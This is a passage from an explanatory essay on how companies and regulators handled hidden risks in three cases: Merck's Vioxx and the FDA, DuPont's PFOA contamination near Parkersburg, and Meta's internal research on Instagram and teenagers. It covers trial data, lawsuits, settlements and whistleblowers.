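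The omission changed the ratio from about five to one to just over four to one, both alarming. The FDA's handling of the full figures probably mattered more. It received the VIGOR results in June 2000, discussed them with outside advisers in February 2001 and changed the label in April 2002. Merck kept advertising Vioxx throughout. David Graham, a scientist in the FDA's drug-safety office, testified that the new label had no effect on how often doctors prescribed the high dose (*Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*).

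The answer came from APPROVe, a trial testing whether Vioxx prevented bowel polyps from coming back. The trial gave 2,587 people either 25 mg of Vioxx a day or a placebo for up to three years, according to *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (2008). *Cardiovascular safety of rofecoxib (Vioxx)* reports that an interim analysis found almost twice as many cardiovascular events (mainly heart attacks and strokes) in the Vioxx group. This time naproxen could not explain the difference, because the comparison group took a placebo. The trial's outside safety board alerted Merck on 24 September 2004, and Merck withdrew the drug on 30 September.

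### What Merck could have known

Merck's chief executive, Raymond Gilmartin, told the Senate hearing that the company had issued a news release about VIGOR as soon as it had the results in March 2000. It had then checked two trials in people with Alzheimer's disease or memory problems, where patients on Vioxx had no more cardiovascular events than patients on a placebo. It had also agreed with the FDA on a plan to track such events across three large placebo-controlled trials, including APPROVe. When APPROVe showed a risk, Merck withdrew Vioxx within a week, even though Gilmartin believed it could have kept selling the drug with a new warning.

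Merck did not hide VIGOR's main result from the FDA or the public, so Vioxx is less clearly a case of concealment than Boeing's 10-second test. It is harder to tell whether Merck could have seen the danger earlier by combining the trials it already had.

Ross and colleagues (2009) later did that, pooling 30 of Merck's placebo-controlled trials with 20,152 patients. Mount Sinai's *Trial Data Conclude That Cardiovascular Risks Associated with Vioxx Could Have Been Identified Sooner* presents the work as a model for independent safety studies. Ross's team counted deaths from any cause together with heart attacks, strokes and other clotting events, and calculated what the pooled data would have shown an analyst at four dates.

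| Data available by | Rate on Vioxx, relative to placebo | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| December 2000 | 2.18 | 0.93 to 5.81 |
| June 2001 | 1.35 | 1.00 to 1.96 |
| April 2002 | 1.39 | 1.07 to 1.80 |
| September 2004 | 1.43 | 1.16 to 1.76 |

In December 2000, the best estimate was that Vioxx more than doubled the rate, but the data were also compatible with no effect. By June 2001, more than three years before the withdrawal, the increase in risk had reached the usual threshold for statistical significance.

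How to treat a result like that depends on whether a drug must be proven safe or proven harmful. Graham complained that the FDA treated a drug on the market as safe until someone was 95% certain that it wasn't. He pointed out that most people take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 80%. The analogy is loose, since a significance test does not give the probability that a drug is dangerous. But he was right that the demand for strong evidence, which protects patients from ineffective drugs before approval, makes it harder to act against a dangerous drug afterward.

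Gilmartin's testimony conflicts with the pooled analysis. He told the senators that, before APPROVe, Merck's combined trials had shown no difference between Vioxx and placebo in "confirmed" cardiovascular events. Merck counted only events that expert reviewers had confirmed, while Ross and colleagues accepted what the trial doctors had reported. Merck's method removes misdiagnoses, but it leaves fewer events, so a real risk is harder to detect. On the other hand, an analyst who repeatedly tests accumulating data will eventually get a false alarm. Ross and some of his co-authors had also been paid consultants to people suing Merck. So June 2001 is a reasonable estimate of when careful monitoring could have revealed the risk, but it doesn't prove that Merck saw the risk by then and kept quiet. Nobody outside the company and the FDA could have checked, because Merck held the patient records.

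### Counting the victims

Graham had tried to measure the risk without Merck's records. He worked with Kaiser Permanente, a health insurer and hospital group whose files covered 1.39 million patients in California, including 26,748 who took Vioxx, according to KFF Health News' *FDA Silenced Expert on Safety Warnings for Vioxx, Sen. Grassley Says*. The study compared the Vioxx patients with people on other painkillers. High doses of Vioxx raised the risk of heart attack and sudden cardiac death to 3.7 times the risk on Celebrex, its main competitor, and low doses raised it to 1.5 times.

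An FDA report on this study estimated that Vioxx had caused nearly 28,000 extra heart attacks and sudden deaths in the United States. In his testimony, Graham called this estimate extremely conservative and gave a range of 88,000 to 139,000, which he got by applying the risks in VIGOR and APPROVe to national use of the drug. *Risk of acute myocardial infarction and sudden cardiac death* (Graham, Campen and colleagues, 2005) gave almost the same range, 88,000 to 140,000.

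The highest of these figures is five times the lowest, and the choice of comparison accounts for much of the gap. Kweder argued that in the Kaiser study the 25 mg dose of Vioxx carried about the same risk as ordinary doses of naproxen and another common painkiller, diclofenac. If she was right, many patients would have been in similar danger on a different drug, and withdrawing Vioxx earlier would have saved fewer people than the totals suggest. The Tan Sheet's *Graham Vioxx study* reports that naproxen users in the published paper had a 14% higher risk than people on other painkillers, which also counts against Merck's idea that naproxen protects the heart. The paper concedes that the study was too small to settle some questions.

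*Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026) suggests that Vioxx may have caused 1.3 million extra heart attacks, strokes and similar events worldwide. Multiplying APPROVe's 16 extra events per 1,000 patients by the 80 million people who used the drug gives roughly the same number. This figure deserves more scepticism because patients in APPROVe took Vioxx every day for up to three years, and many ordinary users took it for much less time.

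Graham told the senators that his own estimate of the harm from Vioxx was equivalent to losing two to four airliners every week for five years. Vioxx stayed on sale during those years, whereas regulators grounded the 737 MAX after two crashes.

### A whistleblower inside the regulator

Graham's Kaiser study took nearly three years. In August 2004 he prepared to tell a conference in France that doctors should not prescribe high-dose Vioxx. According to his testimony, FDA managers pressed him to change that conclusion and threatened to stop him from presenting it. The head of the office that approves new drugs suggested changing it because the FDA was "not contemplating" a warning against the high dose. On 22 September, a manager called the study "a scientific rumor". Merck withdrew Vioxx eight days later.

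After he agreed to testify, Graham feared for his job and went to a non-profit group that protects whistleblowers. FDA managers then phoned the group anonymously to discredit him, according to California Healthline's *FDA Researcher Who Raised Concerns About Vioxx, Other Medications Feared Losing Job*, which cites the *Washington Post*.

Merck had already withdrawn Vioxx when Graham testified, but his testimony may have helped get his research published. In November 2004 his managers had not cleared the Kaiser paper for publication, and the *Lancet* published it online two months later. Regulators also became warier of similar drugs. An expert committee recommended strong warnings for Celebrex and Bextra, both made by Pfizer, and the FDA then asked Pfizer to withdraw Bextra, as *Getting It Right* recounts. The APPROVe result would probably have led regulators to act as they did even if Graham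 had stayed silent.

Graham had less success in changing the FDA's structure. He argued that the people who approve a drug are reluctant to admit that it is dangerous, and that the safety office had no power to overrule them. Senator Charles Grassley, the committee's chairman, suggested making that office independent, but Congress did not, and the FDA still runs its main surveillance system from within the centre that approves drugs.

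Unlike the Boeing engineers, Graham had no secret company document to reveal. He had to produce the evidence himself, which required access to an insurer's records and three years to analyse them. Whistleblower protection could help him publish his results but not obtain the data.

### The 2007 reforms

Passive reporting collects suspicions people already have. Congress went further in the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007, requiring companies and the FDA to produce evidence that might otherwise never exist.

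The Act lets the FDA order a company to study a serious risk after a drug is on the market. The agency must first find that incoming reports and its own surveillance system are not enough to assess the risk. Before ordering a clinical trial, which costs more and exposes patients to the drug, it must find that an ordinary study would not be enough either. If the FDA had had this power after VIGOR, it could have ordered a trial designed to measure heart attacks. Breaux said that the agency had never required one. A company that would have to disclose bad findings may prefer not to look for them, and an order requires it to look.

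The Act also requires companies to register most trials beyond the earliest stage on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public database, and to post summary results there, normally within a year of completion. The summaries must list serious adverse events in each group. Kweder had told the senators that journals tended to reject studies that showed no effect or put a drug in a bad light. Registration lets outsiders see that a trial exists and notice when its results are missing. Had these rules applied to the Vioxx trials, outsiders could have added up the deaths and heart attacks themselves, though the summaries would not have included the individual patient records that Ross and colleagues used.

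The third change was active surveillance. The FDA built a system called Sentinel, which searches insurance claims for signs of harm. Insurers keep their own data but store it in a common format. The FDA's contractor sends each insurer the same program, the insurer runs it and returns only totals, and the contractor adds these up. In April 2024 the system covered 128.7 million currently insured people, according to the Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System* (2025). Drug manufacturers have no control over these records.

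A system like this might have detected the harm from Vioxx early. Patadia and colleagues searched the health records of about 30 million Europeans and found that a strong link between Vioxx and heart attacks was visible by the third quarter of 2000. They put the risk at 4.5 times normal, but their method did not correct for differences between patients, and the figure later settled at around two. They also allow six months to a year for analysts to obtain the data.

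Moslemzadeh and colleagues tried two methods on British records. They first compared current users with past users and found an 18% higher risk of heart attack, stroke or heart failure, a link that became clear after Vioxx had been on the market for three years. They then compared each patient's last three months before the event with earlier periods and found an 83% higher risk, which became clear after two years. The second method may exaggerate the risk, because Vioxx was growing more popular and patients were more likely to be taking it in the later period anyway. Both research teams knew which drug and which illness to look for.

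### How well Sentinel works

Sentinel has been most useful for checking existing suspicions. One suspicion came through the passive system, from a published report of dangerously low blood sugar in a baby taking a beta-blocker, a type of heart drug. The FDA used Sentinel, the active system, to find out how many children took these drugs and how often they had the same problem, and then approved new warnings on the labels.

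The FDA also uses Sentinel to search for harms that nobody has suspected, which is the kind of search needed to find another drug like Vioxx. So far, these searches have mostly found side effects already known from clinical trials. Two of them produced alerts that the FDA investigated further, but it closed both without a full evaluation. That could mean that the drugs were safe or that the searches missed something, and the record is too short to tell.

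From 2022 to 2024, Sentinel contributed to four label changes and one product withdrawal, and in 17 studies the FDA concluded that it did not need to act. Since 2016, the FDA counts 784 analyses, 12 label changes and one withdrawal. These totals don't show how many of the decisions the FDA would have made without Sentinel. A study that finds no problem can also spare patients a needless scare about a drug they depend on.

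Sentinel often cannot answer the FDA's questions. From 2016 to 2021, the agency judged it inadequate for 197 of 330 safety concerns, largely because insurance claims lack clinical detail (Sentinel System, 2024). A claim shows that a patient went to hospital with a heart attack, but usually not whether the patient smokes or what a blood test found. The FDA is adding fuller medical records to supply this detail. Heart attacks are among the easier harms for Sentinel to find because they nearly always produce a hospital bill.

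Passive reports to the FDA rose from 780,000 in 2011 to more than 2.3 million in 2021, according to Fronteras Desk's *Study raises concerns about FDA evidence and transparency*. But more reports won't reveal another Vioxx if doctors have no reason to connect the illness with the drug.

The broadest test of the 2007 Act was a review of 560 drugs. It found no significant change in how long the FDA took to make its first safety intervention after approval, although some types of action came sooner, according to AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act*. An average across all drugs could hide faster action on the few that resemble Vioxx, and the first intervention is often a minor label change. Still, if the new powers had made the FDA much quicker overall, a review of that size should have shown it.

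## DuPont and PFOA: a chemical risk kept private for decades

Doctors who treated Vioxx patients knew which drug those patients took, but around Parkersburg, West Virginia, neither patients nor doctors knew that the tap water contained PFOA (perfluorooctanoic acid), a chemical that DuPont used to make Teflon. DuPont bought PFOA from 3M from 1951 to 2001 and handled it at its Washington Works plant on the Ohio River. Shapira and Zingales (2026) report in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* that the plant had released more than 1.7 million pounds of PFOA (about 770 tonnes) by 2003. Some went up the chimneys, some went into the river, and some leached from landfills into wells.

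PFOA belongs to the PFAS, a family of more than 12,000 synthetic chemicals. Their carbon-fluorine bonds make them resistant to heat and water and stop them from breaking down. PFOA also stays in the body, with a half-life in people of about 4.4 years, according to the settlement memorandum on the US Environmental Protection Agency's website (EPA, 2013). Someone who stops drinking contaminated water will still have about an eighth of the original PFOA in their blood 13 years later.

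Nobody can taste a few parts per billion of PFOA in water, and the illnesses it can cause, such as kidney cancer and high cholesterol, have many other causes. According to the Los Angeles Times' *DuPont Settles Charges That It Hid Toxic Risk Data*, 95% of Americans tested had PFOA in their blood, so researchers cannot easily find unexposed people for comparison.

### What the companies learned

Most of what the public knows about DuPont's decisions comes from documents that lawyers obtained by suing the company. Shapira, a law professor, and Zingales, one of the economists who estimated how much corporate fraud goes undetected, used thousands of these documents to reconstruct what DuPont knew.

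| Year | What DuPont learned |
|---|---|
| Early 1960s | PFOA enlarged the livers of rats and rabbits |
| 1970 | PFOA was highly toxic if inhaled and moderately toxic if swallowed |
| 1978 | Workers at the plant had raised liver enzymes, a possible sign of liver damage |
| 1979 | PFOA damaged rats' eyes and killed dogs |
| 1981 | PFOA passed from pregnant workers to their babies |
| 1984 | PFOA had reached local tap water |
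| 1987 | Tap water in nearby homes exceeded DuPont's own guideline |
| 1988 | PFOA caused cancer in animals |

In the 1970s, 3M researchers found PFOA and a related chemical, PFOS, in fish, according to *Pediatric effects of forever chemicals may last for a long time*. In 1980, 3M's medical director published a study showing that the company's workers had such chemicals in their blood, but he concluded that the workers had suffered no ill effects.

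In 1981, 3M told DuPont that the fetuses of rats exposed to PFOA had developed eye and nostril defects. DuPont then monitored seven pregnant workers and their babies. It found PFOA in umbilical cord blood, and two of the seven babies had eye or nostril defects. DuPont moved its female workers out of the PFOA unit, but did not tell the authorities or the plant's neighbours what it had found.

Two babies are far too few to prove that PFOA causes birth defects, and the scientists who later studied the local population did not link PFOA to birth defects. But DuPont had treated a rate of 20% as alarming in its own monitoring guidelines. The cord blood also showed that PFOA reached human fetuses, whatever had caused the two defects.

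Three years later, DuPont sent employees to quietly collect tap water from their homes and from public fountains. The samples contained PFOA. In May 1984 the heads of DuPont's business units met to decide whether to stop using PFOA, incinerate the waste, or carry on as before. The medical and legal departments favoured stopping. DuPont kept using PFOA, did not incinerate the waste, and more than doubled production.

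The executives may not have thought they were poisoning anyone. A memo about the meeting recorded a consensus that low-level exposure posed no health hazard, although the memo left out important findings. Shapira and Zingales concede that the documents contain no clear evidence of a conscious decision to hurt people. There is stronger evidence that DuPont avoided learning more. When its scientists asked for money in 1991 to study the effects of exposure, executives decided to "do the study after we are sued".

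DuPont took more care with its workers than with its neighbours. It had set strict exposure limits for employees before the 1984 meeting, where executives heard that the plant was complying with them. The memo contains no such assurance about the people drinking the water. DuPont later adopted a community guideline of 1 part per billion. Water in local homes exceeded the guideline in 1987, 1988 and 1991, but DuPont did not tell the residents.

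In *The Devil they Knew*, Gaber, Bero and Woodruff (2023) compared 39 internal company documents from 1961 to 2006 with published research. They found 595 papers on the toxicity of PFAS published by 2002, only 66 of them from before 1980. They checked the documents for six tactics other industries had used to influence science, and found mainly that the companies had suppressed unfavourable research and distorted public discussion. They found no evidence that the companies had paid for favourable studies.

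Gaber and colleagues overstate the gap when they conclude that the industry knew PFAS were toxic by 1970, forty years before the public health community. The 1970 finding concerned toxicity in general, while the later date is roughly when scientists established harm to people living near a factory. Gaber and colleagues also cite animal studies from the 1980s that reported liver damage, and one that warned of a severe health risk. The documents they used came from Robert Bilott, a lawyer who had sued DuPont, so they are unlikely to be a balanced sample. But no one in Parkersburg could have learned from the published studies that the chemical was in their water.

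### A duty to report but not to test

DuPont had a legal duty to share some of this. Under Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company that makes, processes or distributes a chemical must inform the EPA immediately if it obtains information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that the chemical presents a substantial risk to health or the environment. The only exception is when the company knows that the EPA already has the information. EPA guidance now interprets "immediately" as within 30 days.

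The company must report even without proof of harm, but it has to judge its own evidence, which is unusual for event-triggered disclosure. Everyone can agree that an aircraft has crashed, but whether a rat study points to a "substantial" risk is debatable, and the people who decide work for the company that sells the chemical.

Section 8(e) does not require anyone to test a chemical, so a company that never studies one has nothing to report. Another part of the Act let the EPA order tests, but for chemicals already in use in 1976, including PFOA, the agency first needed evidence of risk, and it depended largely on the companies for that evidence.

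Many companies reported too little. In 1991 the EPA offered reduced penalties to those that admitted past failures to report, and received about 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous 15 years. Some were probably about minor risks, since an amnesty encourages companies to report anything doubtful, but the EPA had still been missing a great deal of information.

DuPont also made its reports harder to use, according to Shapira and Zingales. It referred to PFOA by several names, including C8, APFO and FC-143. After finding too much PFOA in the water, it switched to an outside laboratory whose readings were about half as high. It later raised its guideline from 1 part per billion to 150.

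### A farmer's lawsuit

The Tennants, a farming family, kept cattle beside a DuPont landfill. In the 1990s the cattle drank from a nearby creek and died. Local regulators blamed the family for neglecting them. The Tennants had never heard of PFOA, but they knew cattle well enough to doubt that explanation. Through a family connection they found Bilott, a lawyer who normally defended chemical companies, and in 1998 they sued DuPont.

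In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other through a process called discovery, and a judge can order a party to hand them over. This gives an outsider access to records that the company would otherwise control. Among tens of thousands of DuPont's documents, Bilott found a passing reference to PFOA. He recognised its importance after 3M announced that it would stop making the chemical.

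The Tennants settled in 2001. That March, Bilott, the farmers' lawyer, sent the EPA documents describing the contaminated tap water and the 1981 tests on pregnant workers. The agency had not known about the test results until then.

The contamination probably came out when it did only because a farmer noticed his herd dying. If DuPont had lined the landfill or dumped less there, there might have been no lawsuit. Legal discovery can reveal a hidden cause only after someone has noticed a harm, suspected a company and found a lawyer willing to take the case.

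Companies can also prepare for discovery. A DuPont lawyer ran workshops on what employees should not write down about PFOA. In 1994 the company numbered the copies of one memo and had recipients return them for shredding. But managers were careless with email, which was still fairly new, and did not realise that the company's servers kept their messages. In one email, the same lawyer complained that DuPont would rather "save some money" than do the right thing.

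Many plaintiffs agree to keep the evidence secret in return for a larger payment. Bilott gave his evidence to regulators and later donated documents to the public archive that Gaber and colleagues used.

### How the C8 Science Panel linked PFOA to disease

After the Tennants' case, residents brought a class action over their drinking water. They could prove exposure, but nobody had established how it affected their health. Their case survived largely because West Virginia's highest court had just allowed people exposed to a hazardous substance to recover the cost of medical monitoring before they became ill. Most states did not allow this.

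In a 2004 settlement, both sides agreed to let independent epidemiologists, the C8 Science Panel, decide which diseases PFOA probably caused in the community. DuPont agreed not to dispute in later lawsuits that PFOA could cause those diseases. Bilott's team used settlement money to pay residents $400 each to take a blood test and be interviewed, and about 65,000 people took part.

The researchers estimated how much PFOA each person had taken in over the years, using data on the plant's emissions, the water supplies and where the person had lived. They then compared disease rates between people with high and low exposure. By 2012 the panel had found a "probable link", meaning that a connection was more likely than not, between PFOA and six conditions: high cholesterol, ulcerative colitis, thyroid disease, testicular cancer, kidney cancer and high blood pressure in pregnancy.

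About 3,500 of the 70,000 people who had drunk the water had one of these conditions. If exposure doubles the risk of kidney cancer, about half the cases among exposed people would have occurred anyway, and no test could identify which ones. DuPont lost several early trials, with awards of $1.6 million to $12.5 million. In 2017 it settled the remaining claims for about $670 million, an average of roughly $190,000 a person.

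The study cost far more than any resident could have paid, and DuPont had declined to fund research of its own in 1991. Funding for the study came only after a lawsuit, 53 years after the plant began using PFOA.

### The EPA's case and the 2005 settlement

The EPA filed its first complaint in July 2004, more than three years after Bilott's letter. The agency eventually alleged eight violations. The most important was DuPont's failure to report the 1981 results from pregnant workers. The others concerned the tap water, blood tests on people living near the plant, three studies in which rats inhaled related chemicals, and DuPont's incomplete answer when the EPA asked in 1997 for toxicity data on PFOA.

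DuPont settled in December 2005 without admitting liability, agreeing to pay a $10.25 million fine and spend $6.25 million on environmental projects. A spokesperson said the company had interpreted the reporting requirements differently from the agency, according to *DuPont PFOA Settlement Includes $16.5 Million in Fines, Upgrades* (2005).

The fine was the largest administrative penalty the EPA had ever obtained. The whole settlement was less than 2% of the $1 billion in yearly revenue that DuPont attributed to PFOA. EPA staff calculated how much the agency might have won for the 1981 omission alone.

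| If a judge accepted that | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|
| Each day of silence from 1981 to 2001 deserved the full daily fine | $183.8 million |
| Only days in the five years before the complaint counted | $16.6 million |
| Every day counted, but the omission had not directly disrupted the EPA's work | $6.1 million |

No judge had ever imposed the full daily fine under section 8(e). DuPont was ready to argue that the human results only confirmed similar animal data the EPA already had. The drinking-water charge was also weak, because the EPA had drafted its 1991 amnesty so confusingly that it might have given up the right to penalise DuPont.

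The settlement had some effect on disclosure. EPA staff noted that companies sent in many more risk reports after the agency filed its complaint. The EPA also used information from the case in later orders about drinking water near the plant.

### When the time to sue runs out

Legislatures limit how long people can wait before suing, because memories fade and people throw away records. The usual limit for a federal civil penalty is five years. The EPA argued that each day of DuPont's silence was a new violation, so its staff thought they could still bring the case. In 2013 the Supreme Court held in *Gabelli v. SEC*, a securities case, that the five years begin when a violation occurs, even if the government could not yet have known about it. Regulators pursuing old concealment therefore depend heavily on showing that the violation continued.

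People with injuries often get more time. Suppose that a Parkersburg resident had learned in 1990 that she had kidney cancer, and the law gave her two years to sue. If the clock had started with her diagnosis, her claim would have expired in 1992, before anyone outside DuPont could have told her about the water. Under the discovery rule, which many American states apply, the clock starts when a person knows, or reasonably should know, of the injury and its likely cause. (The name has nothing to do with discovery of documents.)

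A federal law also delays the start of state limitation periods for injuries from hazardous substances released into the environment. But in *CTS Corp. v. Waldburger* (2014), the Supreme Court ruled that this law does not override the statutes of repose that some states have. These statutes end a defendant's liability a fixed number of years after its last relevant act, even if nobody has yet become ill. In those states, a company that hides a slow-emerging harm for long enough may never have to pay for it.

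The discovery rule can also work against victims. Once newspapers report that a water supply is contaminated, a court may decide that residents should have linked their illnesses to it, and those who wait for stronger scientific evidence risk suing too late.

### Did polluting pay?

The 1984 memo included an estimate that the incinerator would cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run. With that estimate, Shapira and Zingales could apply the deterrence formula to a real decision. They put the present value of the incinerator's costs at $18.8 million in 1984.

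"Is Pollution Value-Maximizing? The DuPont Case" estimates the harm to local people at $369 million, so for society the incinerator would have been well worth its cost. The estimate is less cautious than the paper claims, because it assumes that PFOA doubled the risk of kidney cancer for all 70,000 residents, including those with low exposure. But even a tenth of that harm would have been twice the cost of the incinerator.

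The relevant cost for DuPont was what it would have to pay if somebody found out. Shapira and Zingales added up the penalties and settlements through 2017 and discounted them to 1984 at 9.8% a year, the interest rate on short-term government debt at the time.

| Payments | Amount | Value in 1984 |
|---|---|---|
| Class action, health study, medical monitoring and EPA settlement, 2005 | $474 million | $66 million |
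| Injury settlement, 2017 | $670 million | $31 million |
| Total | $1,144 million | $97 million |

They round the total to $100 million. Dividing $18.8 million by $100 million gives a break-even probability of about 19%. If DuPont's executives thought the chance of being caught and punished was lower, polluting without the incinerator was more profitable, even if they correctly predicted every later payment. Payments after 2017 would change the result only slightly, since another $1 billion in 2025 would have been worth only about $22 million in 1984.

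Some of the inputs are debatable. The $18.8 million is the cost if the incinerator runs forever. If DuPont had stopped running it in 2013, when it gave up PFOA, the cost would have been about $15 million and the break-even about 15%. Shapira and Zingales also quote a long-term interest rate of 13.5% for May 1984, which suits a 33-year delay better than a short-term rate. Using it raises the break-even to about 27%.

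The calculation also assumes that the incinerator would have prevented every later payment. It could not have removed the PFOA that the plant had released since 1951, so some residents would probably have sued anyway. If it had prevented only half the payments, the break-even would double to 38%. The incinerator would then have been an even worse investment for DuPont, which strengthens the paper's conclusion.

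The weakest claim is that executives must have thought the chance of detection was below 19%. Shapira and Zingales point to four unlikely events: the Tennants found an expert lawyer, managers left candid emails, a court had just allowed medical monitoring claims, and the plaintiffs spent their money on a health study. If these events were independent and each had a 50% chance, all four would happen only about 6% of the time.

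But that is the chance of this particular sequence, and DuPont could have been caught in other ways. Another employee might have talked, or a water company might have tested for PFOA. Some of the four events also had more effect on how much DuPont paid than on whether it was caught. Without the health study, for example, DuPont would probably still have paid to settle the class action. If the chance of being caught were one in three, as Dyck and colleagues estimated for corporate fraud, DuPont could have expected the incinerator to save more than it cost, though that rate is probably too high for pollution.

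It's also unclear whether the executives made such a calculation. DuPont insiders called PFOA the company's "number one legal issue", but Shapira and Zingales date the phrase to the 1980s in one passage and the early 1990s in another. If the later date is right, the phrase is weak evidence of what executives expected in 1984.

The people who made the decision had even less to fear than the company. By 2003, when the press began to cover PFOA seriously, 19 of the 29 members of DuPont's 1984 board had died or retired. Shapira and Zingales found no coverage linking the other ten to the pollution.

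### Why few insiders spoke

Scores of scientists, lawyers and managers at DuPont knew something about the dangers of PFOA. Some raised concerns inside the company, but none is known to have gone to the regulator. One later explained, "I wasn't about to go against the paycheck that supported my family."

DuPont was the largest employer in the area, so an employee who lost a job there would have struggled to find another nearby. Neighbours might also have resented a whistleblower. Members of the Tennants' church shunned them, and people walked out of restaurants when the family came in. The Toxic Substances Control Act has banned retaliation against whistleblowers since 1976, but it gives employees only 30 days to complain and does not protect them from hostile neighbours.

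In a 2024 *New Yorker* article by Sharon Lerner, Kris Hansen, a chemist at 3M, described a different obstacle. In 1997 her manager asked her to test blood for PFOS, a chemical that 3M had found in fish alongside PFOA. She found it in blood-bank samples from the general public. When colleagues suggested that her equipment was at fault, she repeated the tests and got the same result. She believed the company's assurance that such levels were harmless and stayed at 3M for many years.

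Hansen's account shows why protection from dismissal may not be enough. A chemist at 3M could measure PFOS in blood without having seen the company's older animal studies. However, Hansen was describing 3M rather than DuPont, and recalling events from more than two decades earlier.

Another 3M employee did take concerns about the chemicals to the EPA. Shapira and Zingales say that 3M announced it would stop making them only because of this, and that the announcement helped Bilott identify PFOA. They may overstate the employee's role, since 3M itself had told the EPA in 1998 that the public had PFOS in its blood. Still, the employee's warning may have helped expose another company, DuPont.

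Shapira and Zingales propose paying people who report pollution a share of the resulting penalties, as the government already does for some kinds of fraud. They think a DuPont employee would have come forward for tens of millions of dollars. But a 15% share of the EPA's fine would have been only about $1.5 million. An employee might still have risked a career for that amount, but larger rewards would require larger penalties or a share of what the company pays its victims.

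### PFAS reporting in 2026

Section 8(e) still applies and still leaves companies to judge their own evidence. Congress amended the Act in 2016 to require the EPA to assess chemicals already on the market and to make it easier for the agency to order tests.

Factories must now disclose some PFAS releases every year. In December 2019 Congress added 172 PFAS to the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register of factory emissions, with a reporting threshold of generally 100 pounds a year. Washington Works released an average of about 33,000 pounds of PFOA a year, so under this rule its neighbours could have learned about the releases without a lawsuit.

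In 2023 the EPA also ordered companies that had made or imported PFAS since 2011 to report the amounts, the uses and any health information they held. The order would cover old studies that a company had never considered alarming enough to report under section 8(e). The agency has repeatedly postponed the deadline. In May 2025 it moved the start of reporting to April 2026, and that November it proposed several exemptions, including one for companies that import PFAS in finished goods.

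Water testing depends less on the companies. Under a 2024 rule, public water systems must test for PFOA and eventually keep it below 4 parts per trillion, a limit 250 times stricter than DuPont's old guideline of 1 part per billion. The tests can find only the chemicals the rule names, and there are thousands of other PFAS. DuPont replaced PFOA with another PFAS, GenX, whose long-term effects on people remain uncertain. The 2024 rule also set a limit for GenX, but in May 2025 the EPA announced plans to withdraw it.

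## Instagram and teenagers: internal research on a disputed harm

Scientists can measure PFOA in a blood sample, but they have no similar test for Instagram's effect on a teenager's mood. Researchers still disagree about how much harm the app causes. Depression, anxiety and eating disorders were common before Instagram existed. A mother may notice within weeks that her daughter is miserable, but school, friends or illness could also explain it.

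Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook and was itself called Facebook until October 2021, is better placed than outside researchers to find out whether Instagram harms teenagers. It knows what each user sees and for how long, and it can change the app for a random group of users and compare them with the rest.

### What Haugen's documents contained

Frances Haugen, a Facebook product manager, left the company in May 2021 with copies of tens of thousands of pages of internal documents. The *Wall Street Journal* began publishing stories based on them that September. A Facebook researcher had written on a 2019 slide, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls."

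The researchers had surveyed teenage Instagram users in the United States and Britain. They asked those who had a problem, such as loneliness or anxiety, whether Instagram made it better, made it worse or had no effect. The *Journal* reported that among teenagers who reported suicidal thoughts, 13% of the British users and 6% of the Americans traced them to Instagram.

Facebook published two of the slide decks with its own notes and objected to how journalists had read them. The "one in three" figure applied only to girls who already had body-image problems, and the other two-thirds of that group said Instagram made no difference or helped. On 11 of the 12 problems in the survey, all except body image, girls who had the problem were more likely to say Instagram made it better than worse. Facebook added that about 1% of the teenagers surveyed had suicidal thoughts that they felt had started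 on Instagram, and that some of the research involved only 40 teenagers.

Facebook was right about the one-in-three figure, although one of its own employees had written the misleading headline. The 1% figure is less reassuring than the company suggested, since 1% of ten million teenagers would be 100,000.

A bigger weakness is that the survey asked teenagers to judge the cause of their own feelings. A girl who feels worse after an hour on Instagram can't know how she would have felt after an hour of television. She might blame the app for feelings caused by a bad day at school, or fail to notice that late-night scrolling has made her tired and unhappy for months.

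### How far independent research supports a causal effect

Teenagers who use social media heavily report more depression on average, but unhappy teenagers may also spend more time on their phones. The association is also small. In 2019 the psychologists Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski, using surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents, found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being. A committee of the US National Academies concluded in 2023 that the research did not show that social media changes adolescents' health across the whole population.

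Experiments give better evidence about cause. In a 2025 working paper, the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues studied about 20,000 Facebook users and 15,600 Instagram users, and paid some of them to deactivate their accounts for the six weeks before the 2020 American election. Leaving Instagram improved people's emotional state by 0.04 standard deviations, which would move a typical person from 50th to about 48th among 100 people ranked from happiest to least happy. The effect appeared mainly among women aged 18 to 24, and the study included no one under 18.

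Luca Braghieri and two fellow economists studied Facebook's staggered arrival at American colleges between 2004 and 2006. In a 2022 paper, they found that students' mental health worsened after Facebook reached their college. But those students were adults, and Facebook then had little in common with Instagram now.

The evidence on sleep may be stronger. Christian Sandvig, who studies the ethics of technology, says in the Harvard Gazette's *Will Meta settlement reduce physical, mental health risks for young users?* (2026) that researchers have found that sleep disruption is a big consequence of using these apps. He also sees a consensus that the platforms cause harm, a stronger claim than the National Academies made.

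A small average harm to young people is therefore plausible, though the experimental evidence is stronger for young adults than for teenagers. An average near zero could also hide serious harm to a minority, such as girls with eating disorders, and benefits to others. Researchers would need large experiments on teenagers to find out, and Meta is one of the few organisations that could run them.

### Why Haugen went to the securities regulator

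Haugen had no obvious regulator to approach. A drug company must tell the FDA about serious side effects, but Facebook had no similar duty to report its research to any American agency. No law clearly prohibited an app that made teenagers feel worse, and Section 230 of the 1996 Communications Decency Act protected platforms from most liability for what their users posted.

But Facebook was a listed company, and securities law prohibits misleading investors about facts that matter to them. Haugen's lawyers filed at least eight complaints with the SEC, comparing executives' public statements with the internal documents. The lawyers had to prove only that Facebook had misled investors about what it knew, not that Instagram had made anyone ill.

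The SEC route also gave Haugen some protection. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 bans retaliation against people who report possible securities violations to the SEC, and an SEC rule bars companies from using confidentiality agreements to prevent such reports. If the information leads to penalties above $1 million, the whistleblower can receive 10% to 30% of them.

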